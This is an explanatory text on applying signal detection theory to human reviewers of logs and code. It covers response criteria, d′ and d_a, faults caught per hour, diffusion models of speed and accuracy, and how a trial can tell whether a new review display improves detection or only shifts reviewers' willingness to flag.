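Instructions are the simplest influence on the criterion. Wixted describes how one person could take three memory tests, the first with instructions to say "new" only when sure, the second with neutral instructions, and the third with instructions to say "old" only when sure. In theory, the hit and false-alarm rates would differ across the tests but d′ would stay the same. In 1949 the radiologist L. H. Garland drew attention to how often colleagues disagreed about the same X-ray, and researchers later traced part of the disagreement to different criteria. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists were then told to read all the images leniently and re-examine the positive ones strictly. Similarly, the definition of reasonable doubt that a court gives jurors affects their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

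Payoffs and expected prevalence also move the criterion. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether lines were longer or shorter than a reference line. Some lost more points for one kind of mistake than the other, and some saw more lines of one kind. Both groups shifted their criterion in the expected direction, with large effects (1.08 standard deviations for penalties and 0.79 for prevalence).

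But people usually shift their criterion less than the formula recommends. Landy discusses two possible explanations. People may misjudge probabilities, or their evidence may not follow a normal curve, in which case the formula gives the wrong target. People seem especially bad at choosing a criterion when one kind of case is rare, as faults usually are in monitoring. Telling reviewers to flag more readily may therefore produce only part of the intended shift, and a display that pushes them further could have some value for that reason alone.

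Blame for misses probably works like a penalty that falls on the reviewer rather than the organisation. Suppose the organisation considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms, but a reviewer who fears for their job treats it as being as bad as 500. The reviewer's best c is then −1.08, and they would flag 623 sound cases when the organisation wanted 113. This extrapolates from experiments in which people lost points, and real blame may not work so simply. Embarrassment over a false alarm can have the opposite effect. Stanislaw and Todorov suggest it as one reason why people in perception experiments seem slower to recognise swear words than neutral ones.

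The look of a display can unintentionally shift the criterion, as the simulated AI recommendations did in Benk and Miller's experiment. Printing every unusual line of a log in red might shift it too, by making all logs look worse.

All of this assumes the reviewer holds one criterion at a time. O'Brien and Feldman cite a 1971 experiment in which people guessed whether a given height belonged to a man or a woman. Their answers fitted a fixed cut-off better than a variable one. Landy cites more recent work in which the criterion drifted within a block of trials. Drift has the same effect on the data as noisier evidence and lowers the measured d′. A display that only helped people apply their criterion consistently would therefore raise the measured d′.

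### When a shift in c comes from perception

Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) argue in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that an unchanged d′ and a lower c do not prove that reviewers see the same things as before and have only become readier to flag them.

The main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails at its ends and shorter with inward-pointing ones. Simulated observers judge whether lines are "long" (7 cm) or "short" (5 cm). The length they perceive varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and they say "long" whenever a line looks longer than 6 cm. When the lines have no tails, the observers say "long" for 80% of the long lines and 20% of the short ones.

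Suppose outward tails make every line look 0.8 cm longer. The observers still apply the 6 cm rule, but now call 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones "long". Observers who see the lines accurately but lower their cut-off to 5.2 cm produce the same rates. In both cases d′ stays at 1.67 and c falls from 0 to −0.67. Moving both curves up has the same effect as moving the cut-off down because c measures the cut-off's position relative to the two curves.

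Real experiments show the same ambiguity. When two beeps accompany a single flash of light, people often report two flashes. Witt and colleagues calculated from published results that d′ was similar with one beep and with two (0.83 and 0.73), while c was very different. Other evidence suggests that people really do see the extra flash. In a second example, people watch two discs move across each other and more often report that the discs bounce apart if a sound plays as they meet. Again the sound changes c but not d′, but here it may change people's decisions rather than what they see. In a later study of this effect, *Sensitivity and Bias in the Resolution of Stream-Bounce Stimuli*, people listened for a faint tone while they watched the discs. They mostly reported a bounce when they thought they had heard the tone, whether or not it had played, which supports that explanation. So the argument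 of Witt and colleagues leaves the cause of a shift in c open, and other evidence is needed to settle it.

A second task can provide such evidence. In the line experiment by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues, people sometimes had to redraw the line instead of classifying it, and they did not know which task was coming while they looked. The Müller-Lyer illusion changed both their classifications and the lengths they drew, while penalties and prevalence changed only the classifications. This is good evidence that a shift in c can come from a change in either what people see or how they decide, at least for simple shapes.

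Confidence ratings are a less reliable guide. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and analyzed data from 204 people. In the penalty condition, one kind of mistake was penalized five times as heavily as the other. In the prevalence condition, one kind of line was three times as common as the other. Confidence shifted in both of these conditions and in the illusion condition, but drawn lengths shifted only in the illusion condition. In an exploratory analysis, the illusion affected confidence more than classifications, while penalties and prevalence affected classifications more than confidence. Ratings alone therefore cannot show whether reviewers see cases differently.

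The argument applies to most monitoring, because a reviewer has a log to look at whether or not it contains a fault, and a display can make both kinds of log look more suspicious. Witt and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which the signal is either present or absent, such as listening for a tone in silence. They argue that a change in perception then moves only the signal curve and appears in d′, so c reflects only the decision rule. This is true of the threshold k but not quite of c. Suppose a display makes only the faulty cases look worse, raising d′ from 1.5 to 2, while the reviewer's threshold stays at 1.5. The hit rate rises from 50% to 69% and the false-alarm rate stays at 7%, but c falls from 0.75 to 0.5 because the midpoint between the curves has moved.

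In a display study, then, a lower c means that flags have become more frequent relative to the neutral point, which can happen without reviewers becoming less careful or deciding to play safe. The cause affects what a manager should do next. Reviewers who knowingly relaxed their standard can explain why and tighten it again. But if the display makes every case look worse, reviewers would probably say, correctly, that they are applying the same standard as before, so changing the display's colours might work better than talking to them.

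The cause does not affect whether to credit the display for the extra catches. If d′ is unchanged, a reviewer with the old display and a lower threshold would catch the same faults and raise the same number of false alarms.

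## Detections per hour of review

### A formula for faults caught per hour

Effective throughput depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F, the prevalence π, the time t_r to read a case, and the time t_a to follow up a flag. A team can measure both times with a stopwatch.

In a stream of N cases the reviewer catches NπH faults. Reading takes N × t_r. The reviewer flags NπH faulty cases and N(1 − π)F sound ones, and each flag takes t_a to follow up. Dividing the catches by the total time cancels N:

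faults caught per unit of time = πH / (t_r + t_a[πH + (1 − π)F])

Suppose the earlier reviewer, who has a d′ of 1.5 and finds one faulty case in a hundred, takes 30 seconds to read each case and 5 minutes to follow up each flag.

| Reviewer | H | F | Seconds per case spent on false alarms | Total seconds per case | Faults caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.5, strict (c = 0.75) | 50% | 6.7% | 20 | 51 | 0.35 |
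| d′ = 1.5, lenient (c = 0) | 77% | 23% | 67 | 100 | 0.28 |
| d′ = 2.0, F as for the strict reviewer | 69% | 6.7% | 20 | 52 | 0.48 |

The lenient reviewer catches a fifth fewer faults per hour than the strict one, because false alarms take up two-thirds of the working day. A display that increases d′ to 2.0 without adding false alarms raises the number of faults caught per hour by 37%.

The ranking of the first two rows depends on the follow-up time. If a flag took 30 seconds to check, the lenient reviewer would catch 0.75 faults an hour and the strict one 0.56. Their rates are equal when a flag takes about two and a quarter minutes to check. So when follow-up is quick, a shift in criterion can raise catches per hour without any change to the display.

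Prevalence affects detections per hour even more. At a prevalence of 2%, the strict reviewer would catch 0.68 faults an hour with the same skill and criterion. A team that tries the old display in a month with few faults and the new one in a month with many could easily attribute the difference to the display.

If the strict reviewer could read each case in 15 seconds with no loss of accuracy, catches per hour would rise by only about 40%, because the follow-up work would take just as long.

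The formula has no term for the harm done by a miss, so a fault that the reviewer reads and passes counts the same as a fault in a case that nobody opened. That is reasonable if the backlog is endless and unread cases go through anyway, but less reasonable if someone has to review every case before release. In this example, the criterion with the most catches per hour is about 0.73, almost exactly the strict reviewer's, whereas the criterion with the lowest expected cost was 0.46 when a miss was as bad as 50 false alarms. The formula also assumes that the reviewer does the follow-up, that follow-up takes equally long for faulty and sound cases, and that it always reveals the truth. If the follow-up times differ, a team can use separate times for real faults and false alarms.

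### Deciding faster or deciding better

So far the hit rate and the reading time have been separate inputs, but a reviewer who reads faster usually misses more. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and the most widely used account of it is the diffusion model, introduced by Roger Ratcliff in 1978.

In the model, a person deciding between two answers adds up noisy evidence from moment to moment. The running total starts between two thresholds, here "flag" and "pass", and the person answers when it reaches one of them. The drift rate is how fast the total moves towards the correct answer on average, and it reflects the quality of the evidence. The threshold separation is the distance between the two thresholds, and it reflects the person's caution. Non-decision time covers everything else, such as opening the case and pressing the key.

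A cautious reviewer, in this sense, wants more evidence before giving either answer, whereas a reviewer with a strict criterion wants more evidence before flagging than before passing. The model represents a strict criterion by starting the total nearer to "pass".

Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, give the equations for the simplest version. Let v be the drift rate, let b be the distance from the starting point to either threshold, and measure both in units that set the noise to 1. Then

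share of errors = 1 / (1 + e^(2vb))

mean decision time = (b/v) × tanh(vb)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1. Non-decision time is added to the second line. Some invented values show how differently caution and evidence affect the clock:

| | v | b | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 s |
| Twice the caution | 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 s |
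| Twice the drift rate | 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 s |

More caution and better evidence both cut errors to 1.8%, so these reviewers can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. The cautious reviewer takes two and a half times as long to decide, while the reviewer with better evidence gets faster.

Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, tested a version of the model in which the drift rate is proportional to the strength of the evidence. People judged whether a field of dots was moving left or right, and the experimenters varied the share of dots that moved together. The model accounted for the speed and accuracy of the answers, and for the effect of telling people to hurry or to be careful. These judgements took a couple of seconds at most. A reviewer who reads a log for half a minute does several things in turn, so the model is more useful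 there for suggesting what can change than for fitting the data.

Better evidence can help people decide faster rather than more accurately. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*, people had either one source of sensory evidence or two together, and could answer whenever they liked. With both sources, they tended to answer sooner than with the better single source. Their discrimination was worse than standard theory predicts for combined sources, and sometimes worse than with the better source alone. But a diffusion model that accounted for speed showed that they used the evidence almost as well as possible. Evaluators of a display who record only hits and false alarms could miss a gain of this kind or mistake it for a loss.

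### The square-root rule

The diffusion model also predicts how d′ should grow if a reviewer samples evidence steadily for a fixed time. After t seconds, the total for a faulty case has drifted up by vt on average and the total for a sound case has drifted down by vt. The noise has a variance of t, and so a standard deviation of √t. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

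d′ = 2vt / √t = 2v√t

Four times the evidence therefore gives twice the d′, just as four of O'Brien and Feldman's gauges gave twice the separation of one.

By this rule, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 after 30 seconds has a d′ of 1.5/√2, or 1.06, after 15. The table applies the rule to the running example, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 6.7%:

| Reading time | d′ | Hit rate | Faults caught per hour |
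|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 1.06 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 30 s | 1.50 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 60 s | 2.12 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 120 s | 3.00 | 93% | 0.24 |

Suppose a new display halves the reading time and d′ falls to 1.06. The team now reads twice as many cases per hour of reading, but catches slightly fewer faults per hour of work. The display has not improved the evidence, because the reviewer could have got the same result from the old display by stopping after 15 seconds. If follow-up took no time, using the new display or stopping early on the old one would raise catches per hour from 0.60 to 0.79.

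If d′ had stayed above 1.06 at 15 seconds, the display would have beaten the rule. This check is useful, but it depends on the rule, and real review departs from the rule in several ways.

People add up evidence for only a limited time. In *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation*, Tsetsos, Pfeffer and colleagues (2015) showed moving dots to six people for between 0.15 and 4.8 seconds and measured the weakest motion they could judge reliably. If people accumulated evidence perfectly, this threshold should keep falling in inverse proportion to the square root of viewing time. It stopped falling well before the longest durations, and the estimates suggested that people combined evidence over several hundred milliseconds. *Vision for the blind* cites earlier work with a similar task in which accuracy improved only up to about 0.4 to 0.45 seconds.

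The limit varies with the task. In *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, people compared the brightness of two discs and were right 72.9% of the time after one second, 76.7% after two and 79.6% after three. They kept improving, but more slowly than the rule predicts. Starting from 72.9%, they would have reached 80.6% after two seconds and 85.5% after three.

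Those displays kept changing, so each moment brought new evidence, whereas a log or a finished piece of code stays the same. Rereading an ambiguous line may correct a slip of attention, but it can't remove the ambiguity, so d′ should level off sooner than the rule predicts. d′ can also rise faster than the rule predicts. A reviewer who has read half of a file has no evidence about a fault in the other half, but may become nearly certain of it on reaching the right line.

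### Search, then decision

That last case is common enough to need its own model. In the 1970s the engineer C. G. Drury, partly with G. Spitz, divided visual inspection into a search for something suspicious and a decision about whether it is a fault. If the inspector's gaze wanders at random, the chance of having reached the fault after t seconds is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average time it takes to reach it. The hit rate is this chance multiplied by the share of faults that the inspector recognises on reaching them. It rises steeply at first and then flattens out. While it is rising, more time means more hits. Once it is flat, the remaining misses are faults that the inspector has looked at and judged sound, and more searching won't help.

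Suppose τ is 20 seconds and the reviewer recognises 80% of the faults they reach. In 30 seconds they reach 78% of the faults and flag 62%. If a display that highlights likely places halves τ to 10 seconds, the reviewer reaches 95% in the same time and flags 76%. Highlighting cannot raise the hit rate above 80%, because it doesn't improve the reviewer's judgement of what they find.

With false alarms fixed at 5%, d′ in this example rises from 1.95 to 2.35. Sensitivity improves for the case as a whole, although the reviewer judges any given line no better than before. A reviewer who prefers to save time can instead stop after 15 seconds, having still reached 78% of the faults. This halves reading time without lowering the hit rate or d′, which the hurried reviewer in the previous example could not do. In practice, the false-alarm rate might not stay fixed, because a reviewer who covers more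 of each case also sees more harmless oddities.

Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger's *Two-component model of security inspection* fitted this account to data from 416 airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. The model fitted the timing of both hits and false alarms well, explaining about 80% of the variance on average. Of the screeners, 82 had completed an average of 88 training sessions of 20 minutes each. They were much better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, and their hits took 5.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the untrained group. They spent less time on both the search and the remainder of each hit, but about the same time on false alarms. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap may have existed before the training, but the pattern makes sense for a programme that taught people what bombs look like.

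A display can help with search alone. Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search*, cut pictures into pieces and showed the pieces one after another at the centre of the screen, so people did not have to choose where to look. Total viewing time was the same as for the whole picture. In the first experiment, 33 students had 3.6 seconds to find the only one of 24 rings that had a gap on its left. They succeeded in 70% of trials with the pieces and 63% with the whole picture.

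The second experiment used crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, half of them with Waldo removed. Detections rose again, partly because sensitivity was higher and partly because people were more willing to say that Waldo was there. Diaz and colleagues guided or restricted eye movements in two further experiments, and the results suggested that people looking at a whole picture lose time on unproductive eye movements. People who saw the picture in pieces also could not give up early, which may matter at least as much in real monitoring work.

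Whether a team needs this kind of help depends on why its reviewers miss things. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a study of aircraft engine blades, describes three kinds of miss that eye-tracking researchers distinguish. An inspector who never looks at the defect makes a search error, one who looks at it only briefly makes a recognition error, and one who looks at it for longer but still passes it makes a decision error. The cutoff between a brief look and a longer one is fairly arbitrary, usually between 0.6 and 1 second.

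Diaz and colleagues cite estimates that 75% to 85% of misses in visual search come from failing to look at the target or stopping too soon. Misses in medical images can have very different causes. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes a study of abnormalities that readers missed in chest X-rays that also contained another abnormality. Very few of these misses were search errors, while 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. Guiding the readers' eyes to the missed abnormalities would have achieved little, because the readers had already looked at most of them.

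The two stages also have separate settings: how long to search and how much evidence to require. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* calculated the best settings for a model of this kind and found that the best setting for one stage did not depend on the setting for the other. If that holds for a given review desk, a team can tune its time limit and its criterion separately.

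### Scores that combine speed and accuracy

Researchers have proposed several measures that combine speed and accuracy into one number. In the table, RT is the mean time for correct answers, PC is the proportion correct and PE is the proportion of errors.

| Score | Calculation | Better performance gives |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency score (IES) | RT / PC | a lower score |
| Rate-correct score (RCS) | correct answers / total time spent answering | a higher score |
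| Linear integrated speed-accuracy score (LISAS) | RT + (S_RT / S_PE) × PE | a lower score |
| Balanced integration score (BIS) | standardised PC − standardised RT | a higher score |

In LISAS, S_RT and S_PE are the standard deviations of one person's times and errors across trials. They convert errors into units of time. For BIS, the analyst takes each person's average time and accuracy in each condition and expresses each as a number of standard deviations above or below the overall mean. This is ordinary standardising, not the z-transformation in d′. Someone one standard deviation more accurate and one standard deviation slower than average has a BIS of 0.

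*A comparison of methods to combine speed and accuracy measures of performance* (Vandierendonck, 2016), which introduced LISAS, also gives examples of the other scores. A person who averages 500 milliseconds per response and makes 10% errors has an IES of 500/0.9 = 556 and an RCS of 1.8 correct answers per second. If the standard deviations are 100 milliseconds for response time and 0.05 for error rate, the LISAS is 500 + (100/0.05) × 0.1 = 700.

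A measure of ability should stay the same when someone only becomes more cautious, but IES does not. In the diffusion example, doubling the caution leaves the quality of the evidence unchanged but raises IES from 0.76/0.881 = 0.86 to 1.93/0.982 = 1.96, as if the person had become less than half as efficient.

Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, build on simulations they published in 2019 to test all four scores in this way. They generated artificial experiments from the diffusion model, so they could change caution or drift rate separately and know the right answer. They covered six drift rates and 60 levels of caution, from near guessing to near-perfect accuracy. Each simulated group had 20 people, who each made 100 decisions.

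All four scores detected real differences in drift rate. When the groups differed only in caution, IES, RCS and LISAS often still differed significantly between them, and BIS did so much less often. One reason is that IES and RCS depend mostly on accuracy when people are hasty and mostly on time when people are careful, while BIS always weights the two equally. But when the simulations compared three levels of caution at once, BIS still gave a significant result about 50% to 60% of the time, although ability was identical.

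The 2022 simulations modelled the same people working in both conditions, as a trial of two displays might. In one set, a little extra caution raised the average time from 487 to 510 milliseconds and accuracy from 87% to 89%. LISAS differed significantly between the conditions in 85% of 1,000 simulated experiments, and BIS in 6.7%, close to the 5% expected by chance. Liesefeld and Janczyk traced this difference to the standard deviations in the formulas. LISAS uses the variation between one person's trials, while BIS uses the variation between the averages being compared. When they put the variation between averages into the LISAS formula, it behaved like BIS.

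Vandierendonck had judged LISAS and RCS more favorably after running simulations in which they were the most efficient at detecting effects. The conclusions differed partly because Vandierendonck mainly wanted a score that finds effects in speed or accuracy, while Liesefeld and Janczyk wanted one that ignores changes in caution. Vandierendonck also advised looking at speed and accuracy separately alongside any combined score.

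Stafford et al. (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy*, prefer fitting a diffusion model, which estimates drift rate and caution separately, to combining speed and accuracy in one score. They object that accuracy rises with time along a curve, so simple corrections can mislead near its ends. They also note that the inventors of the inverse efficiency score (IES) advised against using it when people trade speed for accuracy. In their simulations, estimating the drift rate could reveal a difference between groups with far fewer participants than speed or accuracy alone. The method works best for short, simple decisions.

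A larger problem for monitoring is that all four scores start from the proportion correct, which pools misses with false alarms. The strict reviewer in the running example is right about 93% of the time at 30 seconds a case, which gives an IES of 32 seconds. Someone who passes every case after a one-second glance catches nothing but has an IES of 1.01 seconds. By RCS, they make 3,564 correct decisions an hour, against the strict reviewer's 111. They would also do better on BIS, because they are both faster and more accurate.

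An analyst could replace the proportion correct in BIS with d′, which would remove the reward for passing everything. The score would still leave out follow-up time, and its equal weights are a statistical convenience that doesn't reflect how much an hour of review or a missed fault matters. It would also be relative to the people and displays in that study, so nobody could compare it with scores from other studies.

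### Reward rate

Reward rate is closer in form to detections per hour. In the experiments of Bogacz and colleagues, people earned a reward for each correct answer, waited for a time D before the next trial, and sometimes waited for an extra time D_p after an error. With ER for the share of errors, DT for decision time and T₀ for non-decision time, the reward rate is

(1 − ER) / (DT + T₀ + D + ER × D_p)

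Reward rate and detections per hour both divide successes by the total time spent, including time spent on mistakes. Reward rate counts every correct answer as a success, so it has the same weakness as RCS when faults are rare. Detections per hour counts only catches, and its total time includes the follow-up on every flag, right or wrong.

For any given task, the simplest diffusion model has one level of caution that maximises reward rate, because less caution causes too many errors and more takes too long. The reading-time table shows a similar peak near 30 seconds. The best level of caution rises with the delay between trials, because getting the current case right matters more when each new one takes a long time to arrive. If a new display opens cases faster, reviewers who want the most correct answers per hour should therefore be slightly less careful with each one. Accuracy per case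 might then fall even though the display is an improvement.

People only approximate this optimum. On average, the participants were slower and more accurate than the best strategy required. The 30% to 50% who earned the most matched all the predictions, though choosing people by their earnings makes a match more likely. Bogacz and colleagues suggest that the others may have cared about accuracy for its own sake, or allowed for their uncertainty about how much time had passed.

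If reviewers behave like the participants in these experiments, some probably read for longer than an output target would justify. Asking them to stop sooner might raise their catches per hour, and a new display that happened to hurry them would get credit for that gain. But they may be right to take their time, because the reward in the experiments included no equivalent of the harm from a missed fault. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* derives the best working speed by weighing the cost of time against the cost of errors, which suits monitoring better than counting correct answers. In the running example, a reviewer who takes 60 seconds catches 0.32 faults an hour instead of 0.35, but misses 27% of the faults in the cases they read instead of 50%.

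## Telling a better display from a shifted criterion

A trial of a new display measures the hit rate, false-alarm rate and reading time per case with the old and new displays. Each measure can rise, fall or stay flat, so there are 27 possible outcomes. Some show whether the new display helped, but a change of criterion or pace would explain others just as well.

### What each pattern supports

| Hits | False alarms | Less time | Same time | More time |
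|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Better | Better | Unclear (pace) |
| Up | Flat | Better | Better | Unclear (pace) |
| Flat | Down | Better | Better | Unclear (pace) |
| Flat | Flat | Better | No difference | Worse |
| Up | Up | Unclear (both) | Unclear (criterion) | Unclear (both) |
| Down | Down | Unclear (both) | Unclear (criterion) | Unclear (both) |
| Flat | Up | Unclear (pace) | Worse | Worse |
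| Down | Flat | Unclear (pace) | Worse | Worse |
| Down | Up | Unclear (pace) | Worse | Worse |

A display is "better" if it gives reviewers better evidence, or equally good evidence sooner. If the evidence stays the same, a change of criterion moves hits and false alarms in the same direction, so it cannot produce more hits without more false alarms. Reading for longer could, so review time must not rise either. This comparison requires no assumption about how the evidence is distributed.

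Twelve of the 27 patterns don't settle whether the display is better. When hits and false alarms both rise or both fall, a shifted criterion could explain the result. When accuracy and reading time both rise or both fall, reviewers may only have changed their pace.

A claim that the false-alarm rate stayed flat also needs evidence. With 100 sound cases per display, a rise in false alarms from 12% to 18% is well within chance, but a reviewer with a d′ of 2.02 who relaxed the criterion that far would catch about 86% of the faults instead of 80%. A small trial could easily report this as more hits with no more false alarms. The team should decide beforehand how large a rise still counts as flat, and call the rate flat only if the confidence interval for the rise excludes anything larger.

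### Why one d′ per display can mislead

When hits and false alarms both rise, comparing the displays requires knowing their hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring memory is harder than you think* that we cannot work this out from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate unless we assume something about the rest of the ROC curve. Using d′ means assuming that suspicion varies as much among faulty cases as among sound ones.

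Suppose that suspicion has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 among sound cases, and a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 1.25 among faulty ones. With the cut-off at k, z(H) is (1.5 − k)/1.25 and z(F) is −k, so

d′ = (1.5 − k)/1.25 + k = 1.2 + 0.2k

| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 6.7% | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 31% | 1.30 | 1.33 |

Moving the cut-off from 1.5 to 0.5 lowers d′ from 1.50 to 1.30, although nothing has become harder to see. The measure d_a, which allows for unequal spread in the signal and noise distributions, stays the same. A display that only makes reviewers stricter raises the cut-off, so d′ rises even though their sensitivity hasn't changed.

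A difference of 0.2 is small, but an ordinary trial could detect it. Suppose 20 reviewers each judge 100 faulty and 100 sound cases with each display, and the new display only moves their cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5. By the usual formula, the standard error of the difference in d′ is about 0.30 for each reviewer and about 0.07 for the average of all 20. A standard test would report a significant improvement in roughly four trials out of five.

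Brady and colleagues give a more extreme example, simplified from a real memory task. Tim and John each see 1,000 objects, and later judge whether those objects and 1,000 new ones are old or new. Tim says "old" to 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones, while John says it to 800 and 150. Tim's d′ is 1.28 and John's is 1.88, and John also scores higher on the other common measures. But if Tim had required as much evidence as John before saying "old", he would have had 850 hits and 100 false alarms, better than John on both, and a d′ of 2.32.

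### How often the error produces a false finding

Rotello, Masson and Verde (2008), in *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures*, simulated experiments in which people had the same sensitivity in two conditions but different criteria. A test at the usual 5% level should find a difference in sensitivity in 5% of such experiments. For d′, A′, percent correct and gamma (a kind of rank correlation), the rate was often unacceptably high, typically above 20% when the measure's assumptions did not match the simulated evidence. It could reach 100% with many people and many trials, because more data reduces random error but not the bias, which makes the bias easier to mistake for a real effect.

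Yonatan Goshen-Gottstein's group at Tel Aviv University has since repeated and extended this work with Rotello. In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments for each of 1,476 combinations of settings. When the spreads were equal, d′ gave false positives at about the expected 5% rate. When they were unequal, the rate was 98% to 100% with 100 people and 256 trials per condition. They also calculated d_a from simulated confidence ratings, estimating the ratio of spreads separately for each person. Its false-positive rate usually stayed near 5%, but rose to about 10% with 100 people and only 64 trials each, because so few trials give a poor estimate of the ratio. The rate was also too high when the evidence did not follow normal curves. They recommend about 128 trials per condition in large experiments.

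Simulated people have exactly the evidence that the programmer gives them, so a companion paper tested the measures on real ones. Levi and colleagues gave 960 people two word-memory tests with the same study conditions. Before one test they said that about 30% of the words would be old, and before the other about 70%. In fact half were old both times. The average ROC curves for the two tests overlapped, so sensitivity seemed to be equal. The researchers then divided the 960 people at random into "experiments" of various sizes, 5,000 times over, and counted how many found a significant difference:

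| People per experiment | d_a | d′ | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.7% | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| 48 | 6.1% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| 96 | 8.9% | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| 192 | 14.6% | 79.0% | 85.5% |

This is strong evidence against comparing conditions by d′ in word memory, though the false-positive rate for d_a also rose above 5%. Levi and colleagues attribute that rise to small errors in the estimated ratio of spreads, and suggest testing at the 2.5% level with about 100 people. The rise may also have occurred because every experiment drew on the same 960 people, so a slight difference between the two tests in that pool would show up more often in larger samples. Levi and colleagues also note that nobody had yet measured how well d_a detects real differences.

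Not everyone accepts that the cure is to collect ratings. *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* replaces the normal curves with skewed ones, called Gumbel curves, that differ only in position. Its sensitivity measure, g′, needs just one pair of rates. For these curves it works out as

g′ = ln(−ln F) − ln(−ln H)

The model did well across several kinds of memory test. But if suspicion follows the normal curves in the example above, lowering the cut-off from 1.5 to 0.5 raises g′ from 1.36 to 1.60, an error about as large as the one in d′ but in the opposite direction. A measure based on a single pair of rates is only as accurate as the curve it assumes, and a team that has never plotted an ROC curve for its own cases has little basis for choosing that curve.

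### Confidence ratings

The most direct way to tell a better display from a shifted criterion is to collect confidence ratings and plot an ROC curve for each display. Evaluators can then compare the displays by d_a, by the area under the curve, or by the hit rate at an agreed false-alarm rate.

The scale should measure only how sure the reviewer is. Brady and colleagues criticise memory tests that offer the answers "old", "similar" and "new", because "similar" is not a weaker degree of "old". A review form offering "faulty", "minor issue" and "sound" would have the same problem, since it mixes how sure the reviewer is with how serious the fault is.

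Reviewers also have to use enough of the rating scale. Levi and colleagues recruited 1,485 people for the memory experiment and dropped 269 for using too few of the ratings. Few organisations could do without almost a fifth of their reviewers, so practice with the scale is worth the time.

Levi and colleagues averaged each person's slopes from the two tests before calculating d_a. That is reasonable when only the instructions differ, but a display can change the spread, so a display trial should estimate a separate slope for each display.

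### ROC curves from response times

If a trial has already finished without confidence ratings, response times may serve instead. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, treat a fast answer as a confident one. The analyst divides each person's response times into equal groups, such as fast, medium and slow. The answers then rank from most to least suspicious: fast flag, medium flag, slow flag, slow pass, medium pass, fast pass. Counting only the fast flags gives one pair of rates, adding the medium flags gives another, and so on, for five points. The analyst then fits the mean and spread of the curve for faulty items to these counts by computer and calculates d_a from them.

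The method was tested on 11 existing datasets, with 1,152 people in the final analysis. People looked for a faint pattern or a letter and rated their confidence. On average, d′ was 1.85, while d_a was 1.36 from response times and 1.43 from ratings. The two versions of d_a ranked people similarly, with an average correlation of 0.88. Both methods gave a spread about one and a half times as wide when a target was present as when it was absent. d′ exceeded d_a by more in people with stricter criteria, as expected from the unequal-spread example.

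Part of the gap between 1.85 and 1.36 may come from a lowered d_a rather than an error in d′. Miyoshi and colleagues note that response times and ratings often carry less information about accuracy than the standard model predicts, which lowers d_a. *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence*, an analysis of 16 sets of perceptual decisions, found that response times carried about two-thirds as much information about correctness as confidence did.

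In memory tests, d_a estimated from response times was too low, and Miyoshi and colleagues advise against using it there. They suggest this happens because people sometimes search their memory for a long time before reaching a correct answer. Log review may have the same problem, because a reviewer can be certain about a fault but flag it late if it is on the last page. The method seems better suited to quick judgements, such as sorting alerts, than to long reviews.

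### Moving the criterion on purpose

A team can also trace the curve from real decisions by having each reviewer use each display under two or three instructions, such as "flag only clear faults" and "flag anything suspicious", or under different penalties for misses and false alarms. Each condition adds a point to that display's curve.

This approach shows what reviewers do when an organisation asks for more flags, but it takes more cases than ratings do. People also shift their criterion less than instructed. Levi and colleagues asked for 30% and 70% "old" answers and got 40.6% and 60%, even though they regularly told people their recent rate. The instructions for a trial should therefore be further apart than the criteria the team wants to compare.

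The most useful extra condition is to keep the old display and instruct monitors to flag more readily. If they match the new display's hits and false alarms in the same time, a shifted criterion alone can explain the extra catches.

### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

Suppose the old display gives 45% hits with 5% false alarms under a strict instruction, and 68% hits with 15% false alarms under a lenient one. The new display gives 66% hits with 10% false alarms. To compare the two, the analyst has to estimate the old display's hit rate at 10% false alarms. A straight line between its two points gives 56.5%, but ROC curves usually bow upwards, so this estimate is probably too low and would overstate the new display's advantage. Drawing the line between the z-transformed rates instead gives 59%. The new display's hit rate is therefore about seven percentage points higher at the same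 false-alarm rate.

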